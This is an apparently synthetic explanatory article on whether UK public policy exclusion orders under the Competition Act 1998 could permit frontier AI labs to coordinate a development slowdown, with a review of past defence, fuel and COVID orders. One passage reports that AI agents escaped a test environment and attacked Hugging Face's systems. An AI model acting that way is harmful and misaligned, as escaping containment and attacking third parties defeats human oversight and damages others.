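# Public policy exclusion orders under the UK Competition Act and coordination among AI companies

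## What competition law forbids rival AI companies to agree, and what they have asked for

A public policy exclusion order is UK secondary legislation that allows competing businesses to cooperate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. The Secretary of State, a government minister, may make one under the *Competition Act 1998* only for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. Ministers made several such orders in 2020 so that rivals in groceries, health services and dairy could work together while the COVID-19 pandemic strained supply. Where no such order applies, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition enforcer, can take action against rivals who coordinate.

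In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar request. He called on Anthropic and the other frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to slow down together, and he asked for relief from the US competition rules that stand in the way. The labs also sell their models in the UK, so a joint slowdown could break UK law as well. An exclusion order is the nearest UK equivalent of the relief he asked for. Neither the CMA nor any UK minister or frontier AI lab is known to have proposed one, so whether an order could cover AI companies is a hypothetical legal question.

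### The Chapter I prohibition

Competition law starts from the idea that each business should decide for itself what to make, what to charge and how much to invest. Section 2 of the Act bans agreements between "undertakings" that have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition within the UK. An undertaking is any person or organisation that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a charity or a public benefit company can be one. Lawyers call this ban the Chapter I prohibition. The separate Chapter II prohibition bans abuse of a dominant market position, which a company can commit without an agreement.

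The term "agreement" is broader in competition law than in contract law, and an unwritten understanding is enough. The ban also covers decisions by associations of undertakings, such as a rule or recommendation that a trade body issues to its members. A safety standard from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could count as such a decision even if the member companies signed nothing with one another.

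The ban also covers concerted practices, in which rivals make no promises but knowingly cooperate and so avoid the uncertainty of competing. Typically one company tells another what it plans to do next, and the other takes that into account. Suppose the head of one lab privately told two others when its next large training run would start, and they planned their own runs around that date. All three labs could be in breach. A lab that delays its own model for its own reasons, without any such contact, does not breach Chapter I.

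An agreement can restrict competition by "object" or by "effect". Agreements that do so by object are so harmful by nature that the enforcer need not prove what they did to the market. Price-fixing is the standard example, and limits on output are another. For other agreements, the enforcer must assess effects by comparing the market as it is with the market as it would have been without the agreement. A worthy motive, such as safety, does not by itself take an agreement between companies out of the "object" category.

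The Act lists examples of agreements that its ban can cover. Most are familiar from ordinary cartels, such as fixing prices, sharing out markets and treating equivalent customers differently. The example closest to the AI case is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A joint decision to train more capable models more slowly limits technical development, and a joint cap on computing power would probably limit investment as well. An agreement of a listed type still has to restrict competition before the ban applies, but the list makes it hard for the labs to argue that research and development lies outside the law.

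The ban also needs a link to the UK. Under the wording in force since 1 January 2025, there are two ways to establish one:

- If the parties implement the agreement in the UK, or intend to, it is enough that the agreement may affect trade in the UK.
- In any other case, the agreement must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK.

Neither test depends on where a company has its headquarters. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so if it slowed that research under an agreement with its rivals, it would be implementing the agreement in the UK. An agreement among American labs about training runs in American data centres is a harder case. If the labs also agreed to hold back a release from British customers, that would look like implementation in the UK. If they agreed only on training, the CMA would have to rely on the effects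 test, and the labs could reply that slowing a training run affects British buyers only many months later, so the effect is not immediate. That argument is arguable, but a company's lawyers would be unlikely to advise relying on it.

An agreement that breaches the ban is void. This matters little to most cartels, whose members never meant to go to court, but it is a serious problem for an agreement to slow AI development. If one lab broke its promise to hold back, the others could not enforce that promise in a UK court. The CMA can also fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and customers or competitors who lost money can sue for damages.

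### Exclusion and exemption

An agreement can avoid the Chapter I prohibition through an exemption or an exclusion. An exemption permits an agreement that restricts competition if its economic benefits meet conditions in the Act. An exclusion takes an agreement outside the prohibition altogether, so nobody has to weigh its economic benefits. The public policy order is one form of exclusion.

Without an exclusion order, companies carry the risk of misjudging whether their agreement is exempt. Until 2004 they could ask the regulator for an individual exemption before going ahead. Now they must judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, unless their agreement falls within a category that the Secretary of State has exempted by order on the CMA's recommendation. They learn of a mistake when the CMA opens a case. With an exclusion order, they know in advance that the prohibition does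 not apply to the activities it lists, for as long as the order lasts.

### Three levels of coordination among AI labs

"Safety coordination" can mean anything from a phone call about a security breach to a joint halt in development, and its legality varies accordingly. This section distinguishes three levels.

| Level | What the labs would agree | What each lab would still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
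| A. Sharing information | To tell one another about safety incidents and the results of safety tests | What to build, how fast to build it and when to release it |
| B. Common tests and thresholds | To run the same safety tests, and to release a model only if it reaches an agreed result | How fast to build, and when to release a model that has passed |
| C. Pacing agreement | To slow or cap capability development until safety work catches up | Prices, customers and the design of products within the common limit |

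The risk under competition law rises from A to C because each level takes away more of what the labs would otherwise decide independently.

Some information-sharing at level A already happens. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article that is wary of the practice, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share safety testing protocols and take part in joint evaluations. An incident in July 2026 shows why such sharing is useful. During a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival that learns how the agents got out can check its own test environments for the same weakness without knowing OpenAI's release schedule. But sharing safety data can also reveal commercial information. Test results for an unreleased model show how capable it is, and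 often roughly when it will be ready, which is the kind of knowledge that makes a concerted practice possible. Labs can reduce this risk by removing such details or by passing the results through an independent body.

Common tests and thresholds, at level B, give labs some say over one another's products. AI Central points out that a company which helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. Even without bad intent, established labs might choose tests that suit their own methods or that only a large company can afford to run. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the lawyer Stijn Huijts considers this problem under the EU's equivalent ban, on which the UK Parliament modelled Chapter I. Huijts distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination designed to limit output or protect incumbents, and concludes that carefully structured talks on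 common standards may be lawful if they do not impede market entry or expansion. That condition would be a sensible guide in the UK too, though the CMA is not bound to adopt it.

A pacing agreement (level C) removes rivalry over how soon each company can offer a more capable model, which is where these companies compete hardest. It fits the statutory words about technical development most clearly, and is the level most likely to count as a restriction by object. The US law firm Holland & Knight, writing about American law, compares a joint effort framed as labs collectively slowing capability development with one framed as joint investment in safety research, where each lab sets its own development timeline. The firm expects a court to see these very differently, and the same contrast separates level C from the lower levels under UK law.

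The distinction between levels B and C is not always clear. If the labs agreed on a release test that no model could pass for a year, they would have agreed to a year's delay, even if they called it a test. A threshold that governs further training as well as release is even closer to a pacing agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, an early proposal by Alaga and Schuett, deliberately combines the two levels. In its five-step scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities (level B), and a failed test triggers a coordinated pause (level C). A lawyer would have to assess the scheme by the pause, because it is the more restrictive part.

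### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, he gave two main reasons for acting now. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to speed up the development of more capable ones, which has shortened the time between model generations faster than safety research can adapt. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He called for slowing training rather than halting it, to leave time to test and safeguard each generation before it goes into use or helps to build the next. His proposal has three steps.

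Each lab would embed independent outside evaluators, giving them lasting access to its systems much like an employee's, with desks, badges and laptops. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of evaluator he meant. The evaluators would check that the lab follows its own safety procedures and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Holland & Knight notes that the step requires no coordination between competitors.

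Amodei suggested that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Holland & Knight describes how this might work. If a model shows a given capability, such as breaking into software without human help at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the ingredients of development: the computing power used in training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The common standards belong to level B and the limits on ingredients to level C.

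Amodei ranked possible agreements with other governments, including authoritarian ones, by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. These would be treaties between states rather than agreements between undertakings, so Chapter I would have little bearing on them unless companies made side agreements.

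Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes the promise about evaluators, which binds only the company that makes it, from everything else in the essay, which would also bind its competitors. The competition problem comes almost entirely from the coordination among labs.

Amodei acknowledged that problem in his essay, writing that some of the most important coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted by Holland & Knight. In a footnote, he described that support as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" ("antitrust" is the American term for competition law). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which attacks the essay, quotes another passage in which he wrote that it would help for the US government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

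It is uncertain how wide a waiver Amodei wanted, because reports of it differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety measures, which sounds like levels A and B. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is level C. The quoted footnote gives no scope, and it offers government mediation as an alternative to a waiver. Miller's reading fits the essay as a whole better, because the legal difficulty Amodei described arises from coordination that would affect pace. But Miller describes a waiver to *discuss* limits, which is narrower than permission to carry out a slowdown, and a UK order would have to specify which of the two it allowed.

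Amodei preferred regulation to a waiver. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", because it also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. Labs do not have to agree with each other to follow a law that puts the same duty on each of them separately.

### How other chief executives responded

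Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the most concrete reply. He called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), another frontier lab, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Miller writes only that the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal.

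None of these reported replies committed a company to a joint limit on pace. Altman's promise concerned evaluators, which each lab can admit on its own, and Musk's three words contained no undertaking. Il Foglio remarked that in any other industry people would call such an announcement by three fierce competitors a cartel. This is a fair comment on incentives, but it goes too far as a legal claim, because companies may say publicly that they want regulation, and may ask a government for it, without agreeing to restrict anything. The legal position would change if they used public statements to signal what each would do provided the others did the same.

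AI companies continued to pursue the request after the essay. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would go well beyond the "narrow" waiver described in the September coverage, and a coordinated slowdown falls squarely within level C.

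On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he did not attribute the delay to any particular incident and that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. He also set out five principles for US federal legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include risk assessments before each new round of training and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent bodies, and he presented the five as a minimum. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

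Anthropic's six-week delay needed no release from competition law, because a company that decides alone to postpone its own training run makes no agreement. The company does risk its rivals using the delay to get ahead, and a pacing agreement is meant to remove that risk.

### The state of discussion in the UK

All of these requests went to American institutions and concerned American law. Amodei wrote of help from the governments of other democratic countries, which would include the UK, but nothing in the reported passages suggests that he had British competition law in mind.

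No UK proposal from a minister, the CMA or a lab is known, but this is weaker evidence than an official refusal would be, because private discussions may leave no public trace. The official annotations to section 2 of the Act, current to 12 April 2026, record exclusion orders for groceries, health services, ferry crossings of the Solent, dairy produce, football broadcasting rights and carbon dioxide, but none for AI companies. The annotations are not a complete list, and they predate Amodei's first essay by five months.

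## The minister's power to exclude agreements

The power to make an exclusion order is in paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the Competition Act. Parliament enacted it in 1998 as one of several "general exclusions", alongside narrower ones for planning obligations, farm produce and agreements that the law requires. Ministers relied on paragraph 7, and recited its test, when they made orders in 2020.

### Who decides, and on what test

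Sub-paragraph (1) gives the decision to the Secretary of State. In UK statutes that title covers any of the senior ministers who hold it, so the power does not belong to a single department, although the business department handled the 2020 orders. The CMA cannot make an exclusion order. Companies have no formal way to apply for one, so a lab that wanted an order would have to persuade a minister to make it. Because the minister "may" make an order, companies have no right to one even if their case plainly meets the test.

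The minister must be "satisfied" that sufficient reasons exist. The legal condition is therefore the minister's own judgement, and a court would review how the minister reached it rather than decide for itself whether the reasons are sufficient. The judgement must still be reasonable. The business department accepted this for a similar judgement in the dairy order, in a memorandum appended to the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Thirteenth Report of Session 2019–21* (2020). (The committee's MPs and peers check whether secondary legislation is legally and technically sound.) Each order records that the minister is satisfied, but paragraph 7 does not require the minister to publish the reasons.

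Those reasons must be "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Paragraph 7 doesn't define these words, but the "and" means that a reason must be both out of the ordinary and strong enough to justify setting the law aside. An industry's wish for help through a bad year would probably not be exceptional. "Public policy" is much broader than the economic benefits that count towards an exemption, and can include health, security or safety.

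The test requires "exceptional" reasons, not an exceptional situation, so the text does not confine the power to sudden or short crises. This matters for AI because the risk may last for decades. But the reasons must also explain why the Chapter I prohibition "ought not to apply" to the agreement. A minister who believed that advanced AI was dangerous would therefore also have to be satisfied that the danger was a reason to let these companies make this kind of agreement.

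In its 2020 memorandum, the department called paragraph 7 an "emergency reserve power" and argued that Parliament would have wanted it read widely. This is weak evidence of what Parliament expected ministers to use the power for, because the department was defending its own order 22 years after the Act was passed, it cited no statement from that time, and the word "emergency" does not appear in paragraph 7.

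The debates on the bill help somewhat, though indirectly. Hansard's *HL Deb 13 November 1997 vol 583 cc325-56* (1997) records peers discussing exclusions for particular sectors, including farmers' co-operatives, commercial property and regulated utilities. Lord Simon of Highbury, who answered for the government, was willing to widen exclusions if they had suitable safeguards. For mergers, the safeguard was the regulator's power to withdraw the exclusion from an individual agreement that harmed competition. The exclusion for farm produce, which ministers were then still considering, went into the Act with a similar safeguard.

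Under paragraph 7, if an agreement covered by an exclusion order turned out to do serious harm, the CMA could not withdraw the agreement's protection unless the order itself allowed it to. The main safeguard is therefore the threshold for making an order, which is a reason to read "exceptional and compelling" strictly. The department does not address this point in its argument for a wide reading.

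### Which agreements an order can cover

An order can exclude either "a particular agreement" or "any agreement of a particular description". For the first option, the minister needs an identifiable agreement. Under the second, the minister can define a category by who the parties are and what they do together, so the order can cover future agreements and companies that join later. The dairy order used the second option, with one category for dairy suppliers and another for logistics firms.

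If the labs had already drafted a pacing agreement, the minister could read it and exclude only that agreement, which would give the government the most control. Excluding agreements by description would be more practical for cooperation that has to change as models change. The wording of the description would also determine which smaller developers could take part, so the largest labs would have an interest in how the minister wrote it.

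In both cases an order can cover more than signed contracts, because under section 2(5), as currently in force, provisions about agreements normally also apply to concerted practices and decisions by associations. For example, an order could protect a recommendation from the Frontier Model Forum or an informal exchange between safety teams.

Sub-paragraph (2) allows an order to exclude agreements "only in specified circumstances", meaning circumstances specified in the order. A careful minister could use it to set most of the conditions they would want. An order might apply only while a shortage lasts, or only if the companies notify the government of what they are doing. The minister does not have to include such conditions.

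The scope of sub-paragraph (2) came into dispute in 2020. The dairy order allowed cooperation during a disruption period, which would end three months after the order began, or earlier if the minister published a notice that the disruption was over. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments asked the department what gave the minister power to end the period by notice.

The department replied that the notice was part of specifying the circumstances. Companies could cooperate only while demand for dairy produce was disrupted, and someone had to decide when the disruption had ended. The order set out when the minister should publish the notice, which left only a small administrative discretion. The department also pointed to a 2012 exclusion order on fuel supply, under which companies could activate their agreements only when a minister decided that supply was disrupted.

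The committee rejected this. In its view, turning legislation on and off is a legislative act. Courts presume that a minister given power by Parliament to make law may not use it to create a further power to change the law by announcement. Parliament can allow this, but only in express words or, exceptionally, by necessary implication. The committee found neither in paragraph 7. It wrote that the length of the disruption period went "to the heart" of the dairy order, and so could not be a minor administrative detail.

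The committee's argument was stronger on the main point. An order can apply only while a shortage exists, but the dairy order made the minister's notice decisive, and a notice does not go through Parliament. The committee's report was not a court ruling, however, and did not invalidate the order. A minister can also easily avoid the problem by putting a fixed end date in the order and making a second order to revoke it early if the need passes. The problem matters more for AI than it did for milk, because somebody would have to judge whether the condition "until safety work catches up" had been met. An order that left that judgement to a ministerial notice would meet the same objection.

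### Past agreements and abuse of dominance

Under sub-paragraph (3), an order can provide that the Chapter I prohibition "is to be deemed never to have applied" to the agreements it covers. That would remove the legal basis for fining the companies for past conduct and for treating their agreement as void. Ministers have used this power. The minister made the dairy order on 30 April 2020, but its disruption period began on 1 April.

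Retrospective protection is useful in an emergency, when companies may have to cooperate before officials have finished drafting the order. It is much less useful for planning ahead. Labs that began a joint slowdown because a minister had hinted at an order would be in breach until the order was made, and the minister would have no duty to make it or backdate it.

Sub-paragraphs (4) and (5) give the minister a parallel power over the Chapter II prohibition on abuse of dominance. The test is the same, but the minister must be satisfied separately that the Chapter II prohibition ought not to apply, and the order describes circumstances or conduct instead of agreements. The March 2020 groceries order relied only on sub-paragraphs (1) to (3), so it left Chapter II in force, as would an AI order in the same form. This could matter if a few labs together held a dominant position and used it against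 a smaller developer, for instance by refusing access to models its products depended on.

### What the minister does not have to do

The Act gives ministers three other powers to release agreements from the Chapter I prohibition. Paragraph 6 of Schedule 3 deals with conflicts between competition law and the UK's international obligations. Section 3 allows the minister to add a permanent exclusion to Schedule 3. Section 6 provides for block exemptions, which exempt a whole category of agreements because of their economic benefits.

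| Does the Act require... | Public policy (paragraph 7) | International obligations (paragraph 6) | New general exclusion (section 3) | Block exemption (sections 6 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a CMA recommendation? | No | No | No | Yes |
| publication of the proposal, with a chance to comment? | No | No | No | Yes, by the CMA |
| an assessment of competition or economic benefits? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
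| an end date? | No | No | No | No, but the order may set one |
| a vote in both Houses? | No | No | Yes | No |

Paragraph 7 sets out no steps that the minister must follow, so a company objecting to an order could argue only that the order went beyond the power or that the minister had broken the general rules of public law, such as the rule that decisions must be rational. The minister may still ask for the CMA's advice, consult affected businesses or set an end date, and good administration would usually involve some of this.

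Block exemptions differ most from this. The CMA starts the process, but only if it thinks agreements in the category are likely to meet the conditions for exemption. It must publish its proposed recommendation and consider the responses. The minister can then make the order as recommended or modify it, but must tell the CMA about any changes and consider its comments. A block exemption order can also allow the CMA to cancel the exemption for a particular agreement that does not meet the conditions.

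One example is the 2026 order on technology transfer, which concerns agreements in which one business licenses technology, such as patents or know-how, to another. Many such licences spread technology to companies that would not otherwise have it, so it makes sense to approve the category in advance. Some shared safety research by AI labs might suit the same treatment. A pacing agreement would be hard to exempt this way, because the conditions for exemption include a contribution to production, distribution or "technical or economic progress", and the agreement is meant to slow a form of technical progress. The labs could argue that making progress safer improves it, but under this route they would have to convince the CMA before a minister could act.

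Section 3 lets the minister add an exclusion only if it appears that the agreements it would cover "do not in general have an adverse effect on competition", or that they are in general better dealt with under Chapter II or the Enterprise Act 2002, which covers mergers and market investigations. An exclusion for sharing reports of safety incidents might qualify. A pacing agreement would almost by definition fail the first condition, and it seems unlikely to meet the second.

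A minister also could not use section 3 to make paragraph 7 easier to satisfy. The power to amend existing parts of Schedule 3 covers only two other paragraphs and exclusions that ministers have added under section 3. Lowering paragraph 7's "exceptional and compelling" threshold would require an Act of Parliament.

Section 71, which sets the procedure for orders under the Act, requires both Houses to approve a section 3 order in draft. Oddly, a minister therefore needs a vote to exclude agreements that generally do not harm competition, but can exclude harmful ones under paragraph 7 without a vote. This is probably because a section 3 order permanently amends the Act, whereas Parliament saw paragraph 7 as a power for unusual, sometimes urgent, cases. But paragraph 7 does not limit how long an order lasts, so this explanation depends on ministers choosing to keep their orders temporary.

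Paragraph 6 has an easier test than paragraph 7. The minister need only be satisfied that an exclusion would be "appropriate" to avoid a conflict between the Act and an international obligation of the UK, but that obligation has to exist. If the UK joined a treaty that committed it to allowing a coordinated slowdown, paragraph 6 would be the natural power to use. A political declaration in favour of AI safety would probably not be enough, and neither would an American antitrust waiver, because a US government decision about US law places no obligation on the UK.

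Another exclusion in Schedule 3 applies without an order. Paragraph 5 exempts an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition to the extent that the companies made it to comply with a legal requirement. If Parliament passed a law that required labs to slow their training and to coordinate in doing so, the agreements needed to comply would be outside the prohibition.

The exclusion covers only what the law requires, and the government held firmly to that limit in the 1997 debate. Lord Ezra proposed that the law presume a utility company innocent of abuse if it had kept to the terms of its licence. Lord Simon refused, because licence conditions do not deal with every competition problem that can arise in a changing market. By the same reasoning, a government's public approval of a voluntary slowdown would not protect the labs that took part.

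### The negative procedure

Exclusion orders go through Parliament by the negative procedure. The minister signs the order and lays it before both Houses, and it takes effect on the date it sets unless either House votes to annul it. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 gives them 40 days to do so, not counting time when both are in recess. Neither House has to debate the order or can amend it. If a House annulled an order, companies could no longer rely on it, but anything they had already done under it would remain valid. Labs could therefore complete several weeks of a joint slowdown under an order that Parliament later rejected.

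The procedure can be fast. The minister made *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) at 1.00 p.m. on 27 March and laid it at 2.30 p.m. the same day. It came into force on 28 March. Both Houses had already risen for Easter and did not sit again until 21 April, so supermarkets could use the order for more than three weeks before any member could speak against it in Parliament. By convention, departments leave at least 21 days between laying an order and bringing it into force, but they can leave less time in urgent cases. For the second groceries order, in December 2020, the government left 24 days.

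Committee scrutiny comes later still. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Health Services for Patients in England) (Coronavirus)* shows that the Joint Committee considered the English health services order on 22 April, 25 days after it took effect. The committee considered the dairy order 32 days after that order took effect. It can report that an order may exceed the minister's powers, makes unexpected use of them or contains drafting errors. It cannot comment on the merits or the underlying policy, so it could not tell the Houses that an agreement between rivals would do more harm than good.

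A separate House of Lords committee, the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, does look at policy. It published "information paragraphs" on the English health services order, the dairy order and the December groceries order. These are short notes for members and a milder step than a formal warning.

Members did object to the dairy order, but Parliament did not annul it. The Joint Committee reported its doubts about the order's legality on 5 June 2020. According to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, an MP's motion to annul the order followed on 8 June, before the annulment period ended on 21 June. The record lists no debate. The motion formally lapsed when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April 2021, months after the government had revoked the order.

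This was not unusual. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons and decides whether to schedule a debate on such a motion. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (2021) counted eight instruments under this form of the negative procedure that MPs had debated in the 2019–21 session, five of them after the 40 days had run out. The society, which studies Parliament, argued that ministers could frustrate the 1946 Act simply by failing to find time for a debate. An opposition that wanted to stop an exclusion order for AI companies would have the same difficulty, unless it could force a vote in the Lords or enough of the government's own MPs joined it.

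The Joint Committee also drew the December groceries order to the attention of both Houses on 10 February 2021, when the order had been in force for a month. According to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020 Work package* (2021), the committee did so because the order "fails to comply with proper legislative practice". This complaint is much less serious than the one about the dairy order, because the committee did not question the minister's power to make the groceries order.

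The complaint may have concerned a footnote. In the same month, the government issued a correction slip to *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2021), adding an address where readers could get a paper copy of a document cited in the order. The slip gives no reason for the change, so its connection to the complaint is inferred only from its timing and subject. The annulment period ended on 22 February with the order still in force.

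The committee's scrutiny did not catch every mistake in the early orders either. In September 2020 the minister made a further order because of defects in the March groceries order, the two health services orders for England and Wales, and the order on Solent ferry crossings. Companies had by then been relying on these orders for more than four months. The official publisher's catalogue entry for the further order, TSO's *The Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order* (2020), records the defects but does not describe them. Parliament's timeline for the English health services order shows that the Joint Committee considered it in April without drawing it to the attention of either House.

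## Orders made for defence, fuel and other supply problems

Ministers made at least four exclusion orders under paragraph 7 between 2006 and 2012, three for defence work and one for fuel. After the first coronavirus orders, they made three more, for groceries, football broadcasting and carbon dioxide. The table lists these seven orders by number because the titles of the first four differ only in the year.

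| Order | Industry | Reason | Prohibition lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 No. 605 | Maintenance and repair of Royal Navy surface warships | Not stated in the order | Chapter I | From 3 April 2006, with no end date |
| 2007 No. 1896 | Missiles and other guided weapons | Essential security interests | Chapters I and II | 3 August 2007 to 30 December 2011 |
| 2008 No. 1820 | Nuclear submarines | National security | Chapter I | From 2008, with a review planned after three years |
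| 2012 No. 710 | Fuel | Actual or threatened disruption to supply | Chapter I | From 28 March 2012, with no end date |
| 2020 No. 1568 | Groceries | Probably a risk to food supply | Chapter I at least | 11 January to 29 July 2021 |
| 2021 No. 1148 | Football broadcasting rights | Not stated in the annotations | Chapter I at least | From 7 November 2021 |
| 2021 No. 1169 | Carbon dioxide | Not stated in the annotations | Chapter I at least | Temporary, from 15 November 2021 |

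The table's entries for the last three orders come mainly from the official annotations to the Competition Act, which confirm only that Chapter I was lifted. The annotations to section 2, current to 2 August 2026, list no exclusion order after November 2021. But they omit all three defence orders, so they could be missing a later order too.

### Warships, missiles and submarines

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* excluded agreements to provide or receive maintenance and repair for the Royal Navy's surface warships, as long as any restriction of competition stayed within the market for that work. The government did not have to be a party to an agreement or approve the companies that made it.

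*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* concerned "complex weapons", meaning weapons that rely on guidance systems for precision and that companies develop or make for the government. It left out torpedoes but included supporting technology such as guidance algorithms, warheads and stealth. The protection centred on a group called Team CW, which included the Secretary of State. A company could join if it had relevant expertise and an agreement with the Secretary of State that named it as a member. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MoD launches a new approach to acquiring complex weapons* (2008), MBDA led the group, and the other companies were Thales UK, QinetiQ and Roxel, which makes rocket motors.

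The order covered agreements among members, agreements between a member and an outsider, and a member's own conduct. All of these had to relate to complex weapons or the supporting technology, and there were two further conditions:

- The purpose had to be to protect the UK's essential security interests and to maintain or develop expertise in these weapons.
- Any restriction of competition had to stay within the market for the weapons and their supporting technology.

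MBDA and Thales could therefore compare their costs on a new missile. The order would not have protected an agreement on the price of a civilian product, even if they had made it at the same meeting.

The order does not explain why the reasons were compelling. The policy behind it came from the government's Defence Industrial Strategy of December 2005, which called for the UK to keep "operational sovereignty", meaning that its forces should not depend on other countries for essential equipment and skills. When the Ministry of Defence announced the first contracts in July 2008, the minister for defence equipment, Baroness Taylor, said Team CW would help maintain the UK's key skills and technologies in missile development.

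Competition law was an obstacle because the companies needed to share commercially sensitive information, so the ministry obtained the order first. It took effect in August 2007, and a non-disclosure agreement in September allowed detailed discussions to begin. The first two contracts followed in 2008 and were worth about £74 million in their first year.

This is the only one of the seven orders known to have lifted the Chapter II prohibition as well, and neither the order nor its explanatory note gives a reason. Ministers may have been concerned about MBDA's position. It led the group and five of the first six projects, so it might have been dominant in the markets for some of these weapons, and favouring other members over an outside supplier might then have been an abuse. But market power cannot be the whole explanation, because a year later ministers left Chapter II in force for three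 submarine companies that the Ministry of Defence described as monopoly suppliers.

The government revoked the missile order after a little over four years. BAILII's *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011* (2011) reproduces the revoking order, which gives no reason either.

The government explained its reasons for the submarine order much more fully in the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* (2008). The Royal Navy's nuclear submarines carry the UK's nuclear deterrent, and the government did not want to depend on foreign companies to design, build or support them. The fleet had shrunk from 21 submarines in 1990 to 12 by 2008, but the cost of the specialised facilities had not fallen in proportion, so the ministry feared the programme would become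 unaffordable.

The Ministry of Defence considered either merging the submarine work into a single company or improving its separate arrangements with each supplier. It preferred to collaborate with the submarine divisions of BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Babcock Marine. These companies would exchange sensitive information and buy some supplies jointly, which the government thought would breach Chapter I without an order.

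The ministry estimated that the collaboration could save £32 million to £132 million a year, out of annual spending of about £900 million. These figures are weak evidence of what the collaboration achieved, because the ministry was assessing its own plan and described all the costs and benefits as "indicative". The ministry expected the loss of competition between the three companies to cost little, because they did different jobs and hardly competed with one another. The same argument would be much harder to make for frontier AI labs, which compete directly.

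Although paragraph 7 does not require a consultation, the ministry held one for 12 weeks. Respondents worried about competition among smaller suppliers, innovation, and how the ministry would police the exchange of sensitive information. In response, the government limited the order to work that only the three main companies could do, such as integrating a submarine's equipment and systems. It left out the equipment itself, where competition was healthy. The ministry also planned to review the order after three years and the collaboration every year.

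The memorandum also deals with EU law, which then applied in the UK alongside the Competition Act. An exclusion order could not release companies from the EU ban on anti-competitive agreements. This was not a problem for defence, because the EC Treaty let member states take measures they considered necessary to protect their essential security interests in arms production. That may be partly why the first three orders were all for defence, though the department did not make that connection.

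### Fuel

Fuel companies normally make their own supply decisions. A government paper on a draft oil bill, published by UK Parliament, notes that no central authority manages capacity in the fuel supply system and that competition drives investment. In a shortage, however, companies may need to know who has fuel and which areas are running out. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* lets them prepare for this.

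The order works through an agreement called a "qualifying protocol". The Secretary of State and at least one other person must be parties to it, and it must concern how to distribute fuel during a disruption. It must also provide that only the Secretary of State can activate it, by deciding that there is a disruption, and that it stays active only while the disruption lasts. The definition of disruption includes a threat of significant disruption, so the Secretary of State can activate the protocol before supplies are affected.

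The order excludes the protocol from Chapter I at all times. It excludes other agreements between the companies only if the companies make them while the protocol is active and in order to carry it out. Any restriction of competition must also be limited to the market for the fuel that the disruption affects. For example, two oil companies that used a diesel shortage to agree a higher price for diesel would be breaking the law even while the protocol was active, unless the protocol provided for this.

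The protocol, rather than the order, sets out what companies may do, and it does not have to go before Parliament. This makes the arrangement flexible but harder for outsiders to check. When the government activated the protocol in 2021, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright wrote in *Oil for one and one for oil* that the protocol appeared to be narrow, but that little information about it was public.

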